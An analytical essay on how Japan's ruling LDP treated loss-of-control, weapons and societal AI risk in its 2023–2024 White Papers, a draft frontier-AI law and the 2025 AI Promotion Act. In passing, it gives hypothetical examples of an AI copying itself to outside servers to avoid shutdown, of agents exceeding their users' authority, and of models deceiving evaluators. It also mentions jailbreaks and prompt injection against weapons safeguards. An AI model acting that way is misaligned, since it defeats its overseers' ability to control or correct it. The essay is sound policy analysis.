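# How Japan's LDP AI Project Team Treated Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Its 2023 and 2024 White Papers

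## The project team, its two White Papers and the draft law

The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed Japan almost continuously since its founding in 1955. In February 2023, about two months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the party set up the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, or AI Project Team, to work out what the new AI systems meant for Japan. The team published one White Paper on AI policy in April 2023 and a second in April 2024. In February 2024, volunteers from its working group of outside experts presented the outline of a law on the most powerful AI models. Japan had no binding law on AI in general at the time.

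Most of what the team wrote concerns economic growth, including computing power, training data and ways to get ministries and companies using AI. It wrote much less about the risk of advanced AI damaging a whole society or worse. That part is still worth reading closely because the LDP, while it governs, can hold up any bill the government wants to send to parliament.

### From party paper to law

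According to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau's *The law-making process*, the ministry in charge of a Japanese government bill writes a first draft, consults the other ministries concerned, sometimes takes the draft to an advisory council or a public hearing, and then puts it into statutory form. The Bureau examines the text before the Cabinet considers it. If the Cabinet agrees, it submits the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

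The LDP has no place in that official sequence, but in practice it can veto bills through prior screening (*jizen shinsa*). Oku (2018) traces this custom to 1955 and finds from lower house records that bills were passing through it smoothly by 1959. The Japan Times' *LDP policy panel calls the shots, not Diet* (2004) dates it instead to an informal agreement of the late 1960s. The custom survives. Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling LDP Formally OKs Retrial System Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the party's General Council approved a government draft on criminal retrials the day before the Cabinet planned to adopt it.

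Within the LDP, the Policy Research Council examines proposals and the General Council makes the final decision. The AI Project Team ranked well below both, under the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society. It could hold hearings, question officials and send recommendations upward, but it had no power to order a ministry to act.

The first White Paper passed through these stages quickly. Masaaki Taira, the team's chair, announced in a post that the Policy Research Council had approved it and that it was now LDP policy. On 9 May 2023 the team handed it to the prime minister, Fumio Kishida. (The blogger nishio (2023) keeps a machine-translated copy of the party's news item together with Taira's post.) As party policy, the White Paper was only a set of requests to Kishida's government, and it bound no ministry, company or court.

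The LDP team's White Papers are in substance lists of proposals, though the title makes this easy to miss. Japanese ministries call their official white papers *hakusho*, while the team used the English loanword *howaito pēpā*. Nearly every section ends with a box of items that the team wanted the government, or government and industry together, to carry out.

The effect of these requests is hard to judge. In the LDP's second White Paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the team wrote that the government had already carried out most of the first one, citing a new AI Strategy Council and money for computing power among its examples. It also took credit for Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that studies and tests the safety of AI, saying the government had acted on the team's urgent recommendation of December 2023. But the team was assessing its own work, and Britain and the United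 States had both announced such institutes in November 2023, so Japan had foreign examples to follow as well as a party recommendation.

The overlap of people is better evidence that the party and the government were thinking along the same lines. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, addressed the team at its second meeting in February 2023 and by May was chairing the government's AI Strategy Council. The council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional survey of the issues, also lists as members Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, another early speaker before the team, and Okada, a lawyer from the team's working group. This overlap suggests that officials were hearing much the same advice from the party and the government's own advisers, though it doesn't prove that the party's papers caused the government's decisions.

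### Who led the team and who wrote for it

Taira chaired the team from its first day while also chairing a sister team on web3, the party's term for internet services built on blockchains. In Gakusei Shinbun's *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives* (2025), an interview from his time as digital minister, he linked the AI team's founding to the launch of ChatGPT.

Akihisa Shiozaki is a member of the lower house and a former lawyer who advised companies in crises. WebX's speaker biography, *Akihisa Shiozaki*, lists Shiozaki as secretary general of both teams in 2023. The McCain Institute's profile, also titled *Akihisa Shiozaki*, credits Shiozaki as lead author of the 2023 White Paper.

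"Lead author" probably has a looser meaning here than it would for a book. In the draft of the first White Paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the team thanked an outside working group for a great deal of help with sorting the issues and writing. The five members it listed were Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey and the lawyers Sanbe, Okada, Tonomura and Koyano. Koyano also ran the group's secretariat. Atsumi & Sakai's *AI White Paper* (2023), from Sanbe's firm, describes the LDP paper as including recommendations from the working group. Commercial lawyers therefore helped with the text from the start, which may help explain why its passages on risk read so much like a survey of foreign legislation.

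Three of those lawyers (Okada, Tonomura and Koyano) were also among the five people who presented the draft law in February 2024. The other two were Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, and a lawyer named Maruta. Okada and Ikegai later served on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025).

The main events ran in this order:

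- **3 February 2023.** The LDP sets up the AI Project Team, which holds its first hearing the same day.
- **April 2023.** The team publishes the first White Paper.
- **May 2023.** Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies meet in Hiroshima. Out of that summit, as Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2024), recounts, came the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on governing generative AI that produced its main documents in December.
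- **November 2023.** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **December 2023.** The team sends the government its urgent recommendation.
- **February 2024.** Japan's AISI begins work. On 16 February the working-group volunteers present their draft law to the team.
- **11 April 2024.** The team publishes the second White Paper.

### What each White Paper was for

The first White Paper, subtitled "Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI", argues that Japan lacked such a strategy. The government had updated its AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022 but had no plans for a 2023 edition. The team warned that Japan was falling behind. Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of the papers submitted to a leading computer-vision conference, compared with 45% for Chinese authors and 21% for American authors. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% in the United States.

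The team therefore asked for a new national strategy and a single command post for AI policy. Much of the rest of the White Paper concerns foundation models. A footnote in the LDP draft defines these as machine-learning models that developers first train on large amounts of general data and then fine-tune for a wide range of tasks, and lists GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, as the first example. The team thought Japan could not soon build a competitive foundation model from domestic resources alone, so it proposed learning from foreign models while continuing to invest in basic skills at home.

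About two of the fourteen pages in the body of this draft deal with risk, and a fair part of those two describes what Europe, the United States and China were doing about regulation. The draft is dated 30 March 2023, the day Atsumi & Sakai announced its publication, although the copy still on Taira's website has "strictly confidential" stamped on the cover. The final wording may differ in places, but the contents page of the final summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), has the same five chapters in the same order, so the proportions probably did not change much.

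By the second White Paper, the team had held 33 further meetings and heard from more than 80 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who has warned publicly about extreme risks from the technology. The team's new aim was for Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country", by which it meant the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to develop and deploy. It also aimed to minimise the risks to citizens while maximising the benefits. It treated safety and competitiveness as complements, reasoning that people who trust AI will use it more.

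Safety gets its own chapter in the 2024 White Paper, taking up six of the sixteen pages in the body. A simple count shows the share of the text that deals with risk rising from about a seventh to well over a third, which overstates the change because much of the chapter is about other subjects. Its last page or so is about copyright, other parts deal with personal data, public education about AI and the AISI's staffing, and only a few lines concern catastrophe.

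The chapter's central distinction is between soft law, meaning voluntary guidelines that a company can ignore without breaking any statute, and hard law, meaning binding legislation. Japan had relied on soft law since 2019, when the government adopted principles for "human-centric" AI and left binding rules to the statutes for particular fields such as medicine and transport. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Japan's policy as an agile, soft-law approach, though it also notes that the government brought AI legislation to the Diet in 2025. In 2024 the AI Project Team kept guidelines as the default but asked for a minimum of hard law for models that carry extremely large risks.

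### The dangers at issue

Writers on AI safety often use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The loanword "frontier" does not appear in the March 2023 draft or in the Japanese text of the 2024 White Paper, which refers instead to "large-scale general-purpose models" or to AI with "extremely large risk". The party was using the word by December 2025, when a successor body, the AI and web3 Subcommittee, asked in the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) for the AISI to become a place where developers have their frontier models evaluated before release.

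Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which the team in 2024 treated as something that might arrive in future. The team glossed AGI as *han'yō AI*, literally "general-purpose AI", but also used *han'yō* for the large American models already on the market. A reader who translates word by word could therefore mistake a warning about a hypothetical future system for a comment on ChatGPT.

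Three kinds of large-scale danger come up in these documents and in the wider debate about advanced AI. The first is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers when its operators try to shut it down. The second is misuse for weapons, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Someone with little training might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The third is societal harm, meaning damage spread across a society. It can be as ordinary as a fake recording of a candidate that circulates the night before an election.

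Misuse, loss of control and societal harms call for different remedies. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, so a government can try to keep dangerous knowledge from that person. Loss of control can happen without such a person, so keeping the model away from criminals would not prevent it. Societal harms often build up from many small acts, any one of which may look too minor to regulate. In 2023 the team instead grouped risks by what they threaten: people's rights and safety, national security, and the democratic process.

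### A draft law on a slide

The draft "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)" was a set of slides, not a bill. The 2024 White Paper reproduces the outline on a single page at the end and attributes it to the working group's volunteers. The law would have put duties on the developers of certain foundation models, but the volunteers listed open questions under several headings, including how to measure a model's scale and whether the law should apply to models used outside Japan. A ministry would have had to settle all of these before the Cabinet Legislation Bureau could begin its examination.

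The LDP team called the outline a *shian*, a tentative proposal, and its presenters *yūshi*, people who had come forward voluntarily. The team asked the government to create a minimal legal framework in light of the outline's "way of thinking", but did not adopt the outline as its own bill. It also asked the government to examine carefully which models the framework should cover and what it should require of them.

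Shades of meaning like these are easy to lose in translation, and the party's English versions of its AI papers differ from the Japanese in places. For instance, the March 2023 draft lists Kudo of McKinsey among the working-group members, but the English version does not, though the team may have removed the name in its last round of edits rather than in translation. The LDP subcommittee states in the English edition of its May 2026 paper on AI that the Japanese text prevails.

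## What dangers the White Papers named: loss of control, weapons and harm to society

### The 2023 list

The AI Project Team took its first list of dangers largely from abroad. In the draft of the 2023 White Paper, the LDP team wrote that Europe and the United States had been looking at legislation for several serious risk areas since about 2019. It sorted the foreign discussion roughly into three areas:

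- Human rights, health and safety. Criminals might use AI, companies or individuals might use it to exploit children and people with disabilities, and authoritarian states might use it to watch their citizens. The team also listed invasion of privacy.
- National security. The examples are military use of AI, cyberattacks, data and technology leaking abroad, disinformation that threatens the state, and AI products with spying functions entering the home market.
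- The democratic process. Foreign powers might interfere in elections, or spread falsehoods about history and culture to inflame opinion. Deepfakes might impersonate politicians and officials, and someone might flood a consultation on a bill with machine-written comments.

In almost all these examples, somebody uses AI to do harm. The team introduced the list by saying that better foundation models would make misuse more dangerous, so unintended damage from an AI system has no obvious place in it. The draft does not mention AGI, people losing control of an AI system, or biological or chemical weapons.

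The team knew that larger models could improve abruptly. It cited research showing that performance rises dramatically once training uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. People who worry about loss of control often point to such jumps because they make it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do, but the team cited the research only to argue that Japan needed more computing power.

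The team made modest requests on risk. It asked the government to study foreign rules, examine where Japan might need its own measures, including legislation, and take part in international rule-making. Danger was only part of the reason, as the team also argued that AI products cross borders and that the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies, so Japan would eventually lose more than it gained by keeping a completely different set of rules.

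### One sentence on losing control

By April 2024, the LDP team had added loss of control to its White Paper. That year's safety chapter opened with a list of risks, ordered roughly by how immediate they were. Some had already appeared, such as biased or invented output, cyberattacks, fraud using fake voices and videos, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its developer's limits. Others were starting to appear, including rising unemployment, addiction to AI, and system-wide failures in finance, medicine and transport.

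The team discussed AGI last, writing that experts around the world were already warning that it could one day arrive, that humans could become unable to control AI, and that a destructive situation could follow.

The three chapters of the White Paper contain nothing else on the subject. The team passed on a warning without saying whether it agreed. It named no expert, gave no date or probability, and did not explain how people would lose control. An AI system might resist being shut down, for instance, or people might hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, and a government would prepare differently for each. Its phrase for the outcome, *hakaiteki na jitai* ("a destructive situation"), could mean anything from a long power cut to the end of humanity.

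No recommendation follows from the AGI warning either. The closest is the request for a minimum of binding law on models with extremely large risks, which could in principle cover a system that escapes control, but the team justified it by public safety and national security and never connected it to AGI. The team wanted the AISI to work on evaluation standards, methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), teaching materials and third-party audits. It also asked for research into attacks on AI systems and ways to prevent invented answers. If the team had used the AGI warning to guide policy, it would probably have asked for something more specific, such as tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators.

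Yoshua Bengio may have influenced the sentence. On 7 March 2024, five weeks before publication, he and Yutaka Matsuo spoke to the team at a session called "Government Policy for Advanced AI Systems". Of the 33 hearings listed in the annex, only this one has a title that singles out advanced AI. But the annex gives only the date, title and speakers, not what they said, and no published document shows that the hearing led to the sentence. The team could also have learned of such warnings elsewhere, including from Britain's AI Safety Summit, which it discusses in the same chapter.

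(Bengio later chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Japan's member on its advisory panel was Hiroaki Kitano, another of the team's speakers.)

### "Worry must not deter use"

The paragraph straight after the AGI warning changes direction. Concern about risk, the team wrote, must not become a reason to hesitate over using or developing AI. Japan should minimise the risks and then innovate in a safe environment without shrinking back too far. The team did not lay this out as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

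1. AI brings large benefits, and Japan loses by holding back.
2. Government and industry can keep the risks small while people go on using and developing AI.
3. When something does go wrong, they will notice and respond in time.
4. Guidelines keep up with a fast-moving technology better than rigid rules do.

If all four hold, worry about AI is a reason to manage it better and a poor reason to do without it.

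For ordinary harm this is fairly convincing. If a town office's chatbot gives some wrong answers about welfare benefits, the office can correct them, compensate the people who were misled, and learn about the chatbot's weaknesses. Holding back also has drawbacks. The team reported that Japanese organisations were slow to adopt AI partly because they feared the risks or worried about breaking rules, and it expected many to fall behind as they had with cloud computing.

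The third premise fails for irreversible harm. A government can't respond in time to a loss of control, because losing control takes away its ability to respond. No one could learn from the first failure and do better the next time, either.

If waiting for better safety tests means losing benefits worth *B* but lowers the probability of a harm of size *L* by *d*, waiting is worth it when *d* × *L* is greater than *B*. With the town office's chatbot, the harm is small and partly recoverable, so a long delay is rarely worthwhile. With a catastrophe, *L* is so large that lowering its probability by even one in a thousand could justify a considerable delay.

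This doesn't prove that Japan should have waited, because *d* might be close to zero. American companies were building the largest models in 2024, and a Japanese hospital that refused to use one would hardly have affected when AGI arrives or how safe it is. The team also warned elsewhere in the White Paper that the risks might become a "black box" to a country without its own research capacity, which suggests that holding back could leave Japan less able to judge the danger.

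These replies work well for the use of AI but less well for the development of the most powerful models, where a developer's decision to wait could make a difference. The team's sentence covers both use and development. The team objected only to excessive caution and left room for some binding law, but it made that law depend on the size of the risk and on what other countries were doing, without considering whether the harm would be reversible.

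### Weapons among the fake videos

The 2024 White Paper mentions biological and chemical weapons only once in its body, in the part on disinformation. After describing how easily people could now fake a street scene or a celebrity's face, the LDP team wrote that developers were adding safeguards to stop models from explaining how to make guns, explosives or biological and chemical weapons, or how to use them for terrorism.

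The team acknowledged that the contest between the safeguards and malicious users was an *itachigokko*, a cat-and-mouse game in which each fix is followed by a new way around it. Its example was prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override its developer's.

A society can live with a cat-and-mouse game over fake celebrity videos, but the same game over instructions for a nerve agent is much more worrying because one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The team did not draw this distinction, and none of the five recommendations at the end of the part mentions weapons. The team seems to have thought of weapons instructions as one more kind of illegal content. A specialist in biological weapons would ask other questions, such as whether a model gives a novice real help beyond what textbooks offer, and whether that person could get the materials.

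The 2023 White Paper's concern with military use of AI is different from the 2024 paper's concern about a private person getting instructions from a chatbot. The 2023 paper listed military use under national security without explanation, but the phrase ordinarily refers to armed forces using AI, for example to choose targets or steer drones. Governments can negotiate with each other over what their armies do, whereas the chatbot problem falls first on the company that runs the model. The two papers therefore do not show a single growing concern about weapons, and the 2024 safety chapter does not mention military use.

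### Where the proposals went

The team was far more specific about societal harm. All five recommendations in the disinformation part deal with it:

- The government should create the rules needed for faster removal of illegal content, including impersonation videos, and for more openness from online platforms.
- It should settle on a comprehensive set of measures against false information by about the summer of 2024.
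- Government and industry should develop technology that detects AI-generated images and video.
- They should also promote fact-checking, and media literacy from childhood to old age.
- Companies should do in Japan what 20 global firms had promised in Munich in February 2024, when they signed an accord against deceptive uses of AI in elections.

The summer target is the only deadline in the safety chapter's recommendations. The team had reasons for urgency. Many countries were voting in 2024, and it noted that false reports during a disaster or an accident can cost lives. It had also held two hearings on disinformation, one less than a month before publication. The team made no separate recommendation on fraud, though the measures against impersonation videos would help with it.

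The team asked the government to consider whether it needed to revise the laws on medicine, finance and automated driving to address failures in these critical sectors. This suited Japan's habit of regulating AI field by field. In each field, a ministry already had a law to amend and companies to supervise, but nobody in the government had a similar starting point for AGI.

The White Papers gave limited attention to jobs. In the 2023 draft, the LDP team quoted Matsuo's view that AI would probably affect nearly all white-collar work, then treated the subject mainly as a matter for business and asked for a survey of the effects on Japanese industry. In 2024, the team listed rising unemployment and AI addiction among the emerging concerns, but the safety chapter has no proposals on either.

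### What English readers saw

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), a five-page English summary, keeps the proposals on disinformation, elections and a minimum legal framework. It omits the AGI warning and the sentence on weapons, including the admission about cat and mouse. A foreign reader who relied on the summary would not have known that the team had mentioned either danger.

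The omission was probably innocent. The Japanese summary slides at the back of the full White Paper leave out the same two sentences. Those slides list the main recommendations, and neither danger had led to one.

The team wanted to minimise risks to citizens while maximising *rieki*, which can mean either profit or benefit. "Benefit" is the natural reading because the Japanese sentence is about citizens, but the English summary says "maximizing profits". The Diplomat's *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?* (2024) then attributed the party's text to the Japanese government, and the extract in the Boston Global Forum's repost lists "maximizing profits" among that government's aims. An English reader could easily conclude that Japan was weighing company earnings against public safety.

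### The language of 2026

The team's successor, the AI and web3 Subcommittee, published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) on 19 May 2026. It counted three earlier White Papers, so the party had issued another one since April 2024. By 2026 the subcommittee was writing mainly about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and it described technology as approaching AGI at increasing speed.

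On 17 March 2026 the subcommittee heard from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) quotes Legg in its opening chapter on the scale of the change to come, but does not cite Legg for any particular danger. The quotation is slightly more threatening in Japanese, where Legg speaks of a tremendous transformation bearing down on human society (*semaru*). The English edition has "an enormous transformation that will change human society". Legg may well have spoken in English, in which case the Japanese translator added the threatening tone.

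The risk passages are in the last chapter and are much more concrete than those of 2024. The subcommittee warned that malfunctioning agents could cause serious, widespread damage outside the digital world, to people's lives and property and to national security. In a section on finance, it also raised the case of an agent that exceeds the authority its user gave it. The subcommittee treated this small, commercial form of loss of control as a consumer protection issue.

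The Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee covered cyberattacks in the most detail, citing two disclosures by the American AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large espionage campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. In April 2026 it withheld its new model, Mythos, from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. The subcommittee concluded that attackers who got such abilities first could overwhelm existing defences. It asked the government to start checking its own systems and those of essential services without waiting for a new cyber defence law to take effect. It also wanted officials to follow the safety documents that AI developers publish about their models.

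The subcommittee also changed its view of timing. It wrote that lawmakers should give up the old idea of starting work on legislation only after a serious accident. This partly repairs the weak third premise of 2024, though the subcommittee cited the speed of technical change as its reason and did not discuss irreversible harm.

The 2024 White Paper added a section on jobs, which proposed regular surveys, retraining and better job placement. It no longer mentioned biological and chemical weapons. It also treated military use of AI as an aim, where the 2023 paper had called it a risk. The subcommittee wrote that Japan had no choice but to use AI in defence, and urged the defence ministry to prepare for "AI and Data Centric Warfare".

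The subcommittee made a recommendation on AGI, which the team had not done in 2024. It wrote that, as progress towards AGI speeds up, Japan should lead international talks on auditing especially powerful models at the right time and on containing any that become a threat to society. The warning was no longer attributed to unnamed experts. The subcommittee assigned this work to the communications ministry, through the Hiroshima AI Process, but did not explain what containing a model would involve.

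## What the draft law would have required, and what became of it

In 2024, the AI Project Team asked for binding law only for AI models with "extremely large risk", a phrase it never defined. It gave no threshold, named no model and did not list the harms that would count. It wrote more loosely of AI that could shake citizens' safety and peace of mind, and argued that the developers of such AI should have minimum legal duties on safety and transparency.

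The team explained only briefly why it wanted to go beyond guidelines. It wrote that AI was taking on important roles in society and that in some settings it must not be a black box. The volunteers' slides, the LDP working group's *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), are much more specific. Unlike the team, the volunteers referred to "frontier AI models" throughout.

### Designation and the seven duties

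The law's stated purpose was to minimise the risk of AI violating people's rights and interests while maximising the benefits of its sound development. The purpose clause does not mention national security, weapons or catastrophe. The state would also have promoted AI by subsidising research, training specialists and strengthening the AISI.

Under the draft law, the state would designate developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose as "specified AI foundation model developers", and only they would have binding duties. The White Paper team wanted law for models with extremely large risk, while the volunteers suggested selecting developers by measures such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data and whether the model is for general use. Scale is easier to measure than danger but can be a poor guide to it, since a small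 model trained on genetic data might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon than a much larger chatbot.

The volunteers took the duties from the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. By the volunteers' count, 15 companies had made eight commitments. Seven of these became legal duties in the draft:

| Duty in the draft law | US commitment | Difference |
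|---|---|---|
| Test AI "in particularly high-risk areas", in-house and with outsiders | Red-team for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, including biological and cyber dangers | The draft names no dangers |
| Share risk information among companies and government | Share information on safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | The draft has only the general term |
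| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights | The same, plus safeguards against insiders | The draft omits insiders |
| Promote the finding and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Give third parties incentives to do so | Little |
| Adopt ways of telling users that generative AI is in use | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarks | The draft names no technique |
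| Publish the AI's capabilities and limits | The same, plus suitable and unsuitable uses and societal risks | The draft is shorter |
| Promote research on societal risks | Prioritise such research, including on bias and privacy | The draft is shorter |

(A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

The eighth commitment, to build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, would have been hard to enforce, and the volunteers left it out.

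The change to the testing duty matters most. The American wording describes what testers should look for, such as biological danger. The Japanese phrase, *toku ni risuku no takai ryōiki ni okeru AI*, could refer to where people use the AI, such as a hospital or a bank. On that reading, a general chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen might not need testing. The volunteers probably didn't intend this, because they printed the English commitment beside their own text on one slide. But the White Paper's one-page outline leaves out that comparison, so its readers had no sign that the dangers included weapons.

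All seven are duties to put arrangements in place (*taisei seibi gimu*), and they concern a company's procedures more than the safety of its product. A developer that tested a model, found a serious danger and released the model anyway might still have complied. None of the duties requires a developer to be able to shut a model down, a precaution that someone worried about loss of control would probably ask for early on.

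### Standards, reports and penalties

The law would have stated the duties only in general terms, leaving companies or industry associations to write the standards and codes of conduct specifying what they meant in practice. The volunteers called this co-regulation and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, under which private standards bodies work out the detail of general legal requirements. They also included a diagram of Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms.

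There are good reasons for this approach, since a statute that listed specific tests would soon be out of date and the companies know the most about their own models. But the approach would also have let the companies help decide how hard their own tests should be. If the industry's code did not mention biological weapons, the phrase "particularly high-risk areas" would give an official little basis for requiring tests for that risk.

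Designated developers would have had to report regularly to the state, or to a third party such as the AISI, on their compliance. The state would have reviewed the reports, consulting outside stakeholders if it chose, and published its assessment. In certain cases it could have asked a developer to correct its arrangements. If a developer broke its duties, or an incident occurred, officials could have demanded a report or inspected the premises.

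The volunteers were inconsistent about penalties. On the slide about supervision, fines and criminal penalties apply to breaches of the reporting duty or of an order, while in the one-page outline they apply to breaches of "duties" in general. Under the slide's narrower version, a company with poor testing could avoid a fine by reporting honestly and obeying any order. The outline also does not explain what orders the state could give. It mentions orders only in its provisions on penalties, and its provisions on supervision allow only for asking a developer to make corrections.

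### The open questions

The volunteers marked many points as undecided:

- whether a law should single out the developers of foundation models at all, and how to justify doing so
- how to measure scale and purpose
- whether the state should designate developers on its own initiative or have them notify it first, and whether it should punish those who fail to notify
- whether officials should have powers to investigate before designating a developer
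- whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan
- whether private bodies should write the standards or issue certificates
- whether developers should publish their reports as well as send them to the state
- how large the fines should be, and when a breach should be a crime
- when the law should take effect.

Some of these are details that any ministry would expect to settle later, but the questions about reach and notification are more basic. Without the power to investigate before designation, for instance, the state would depend on what a developer chose to tell it about its model, which was one of the problems the law was meant to solve.

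### The case for legislating

The volunteers argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding rules while Japan was not. The comparison was weakest for the United States because, as they acknowledged, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies and did not directly regulate companies. They had better evidence in a proposed US rule on cloud computing, which included criminal penalties for violations.

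They then described two things that could go wrong if Japan alone had no such law.

In one scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process and similar frameworks builds a frontier model, and services based on it spread in Japan. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it can't assess the risk. The volunteers described this as a possible threat to economic security.

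In the other, a large Western developer voluntarily gives Japan some information in normal times. When trouble occurs, the developer deals first with the American and European authorities, who have legal powers over it, and gives them the details. Japan learns less and later, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

Both scenarios are about Japan's lack of information. The "trouble" could in principle be an AI system escaping control, but the volunteers did not specify, and their argument would be the same if it were a data leak. They wanted to fix Japan's position relative to other governments. Neither scenario would arise if every regulator were equally well informed, even if the models were still dangerous.

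This worry is reasonable, because a government that knows nothing about a model can't respond to its dangers, including catastrophic ones. But the draft would have solved the problem only partly. Regular reports would be of little use in an emergency, and the outline contains no explicit duty to report an incident promptly. Officials could have demanded a report after an incident, but only once they had learned of it. A well-written standard under the duty to share risk information might have filled this gap. Developers outside international frameworks would also be the hardest for Japan to compel.

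### A pathogen case

Suppose that a foreign company offers a large chatbot in Japan over the internet. Researchers in Osaka discover that the chatbot gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous pathogen, by spotting errors in the laboratory procedure and correcting them. The company plans to release a stronger version in a month. Under the draft, the state's position would have been roughly this:

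1. *Designation.* The state could designate the company if its model met the tests of scale and purpose and if the law reached foreign developers. The volunteers had settled neither point. A small specialist model for biology would be more likely to escape. The American executive order dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one, at 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶. The draft has no equivalent.
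2. *Testing.* The company would have a duty to test AI in particularly high-risk areas. Whether that included help with pathogens would depend on the industry's standards.
3. *Discovery.* The state would probably hear of the problem from the researchers, unless the company's arrangements for sharing risk information worked well.
4. *Investigation.* Officials could demand a report if the discovery counted as an "incident". The outline does not define the word, and nobody has yet come to harm. They could also inspect premises, though in practice only those in Japan unless the company's home government agreed.
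5. *Correction.* The state could publish its assessment and ask the company to improve its arrangements.
6. *Penalties.* The state could fine the company for breaking its duties or disobeying an order. It might struggle to collect from a company with no office or assets in Japan. A private certification body, if one existed, could withdraw its certificate.

The volunteers' outline gave the state no power to delay or block a model's release at any of these steps, or to take a model off the market. A ministry might have added such a power while turning the outline into a bill.

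The volunteers could reply that Japan has little real power to stop a foreign release, and that publicity and fines would influence a large company that wants Japanese customers. This is quite plausible for an established American developer, but much less so for a company that puts its weights online for anyone to download, because correcting the company's procedures afterward would not remove the copies.

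### The government's own study

The government had begun its own study of AI rules in November 2023, before the volunteers presented their draft, and published the results in May 2024 in the AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). The Strategy Team came close to the volunteers' approach and also used the term "co-regulation." It considered legal duties for the developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, with basic requirements in a statute and the details in standards that officials and companies would write together at the AISI or a similar body.

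The Strategy Team went further on some points. It wrote that any system should cover foreign companies, and raised the possibility of acting against companies that ignored the rules at the point where others supply or use their AI. In the pathogen case, that might mean dealing with the Japanese businesses that offer the chatbot to customers. The team also doubted that a model's scale would remain a good guide to its abilities. It warned that because the technology is so opaque, officials could come to depend on the companies they supervise, a form of regulatory capture, and proposed gathering specialists in a body such as the AISI to prevent this.

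The Strategy Team mentioned weapons and terrorism among security risks. It listed AI that disobeys instructions or attacks people under "other risks", next to job losses, and attributed that warning to academics. It did not recommend a law outright and wrote only that the government might consider whether one was necessary.

A study group under the AI Strategy Council took over in August 2024. Prime Minister Kishida affirmed at its opening that any new legislation would be friendly to innovation and business, according to Japan Up Close (2024). The group heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta, among others. Ikegai and Tonomura, who had helped write the draft, were members, and Okada sat on the council above it, so the outcome can't be explained by officials not knowing about the draft.

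### A gap marked "none"

The group and the council published their interim report, the Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ*, in February 2025. They named the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a danger, which the White Paper had listed alongside fake videos. In a single sentence, they recommended that the relevant ministries consider what more they needed to do.

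Loss of control appears in a table that matches risks from AI with the Japanese laws that already apply. Copyright infringement, deepfakes, biased hiring and carbon emissions each have at least one law listed. The last row covers humans becoming unable to control AGI, which could cause social disruption, and it is the only row with "none" under existing law. The group made no specific proposal to fill the gap.

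The group's general principle helps explain why. It wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to deal with a problem voluntarily. It argued that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that new rules might make them too hesitant about research and new services. That worry is sensible for a domestic start-up. It applies less to the case the volunteers raised, a foreign developer outside international frameworks, because Japan could expect little voluntary effort from such a developer.

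Events abroad had also weakened the argument that Japan was falling behind other regulators. An English version of the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's draft *Interim Report* presents the American executive order as current policy. The final version adds that the new US administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The AI Promotion Act

The Cabinet approved a bill in late February 2025 (JD Supra, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*), and the Diet passed it in May. The government's one-page summary of the bill begins with Japan's low investment in AI and its citizens' low use of it. It also cites a survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use and 77% wanted regulation.

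The AI Promotion Act created a headquarters under the prime minister and provided for a basic plan and national guidelines. Companies must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government can investigate, analyse cases where AI violates people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The summary lists no designation of powerful models, no safety duties like the seven in the draft, no regular safety reports and no penalties. In the pathogen case, officials could ask the company questions and advise it to fix the model, but they could not fine it under the Act if it refused.

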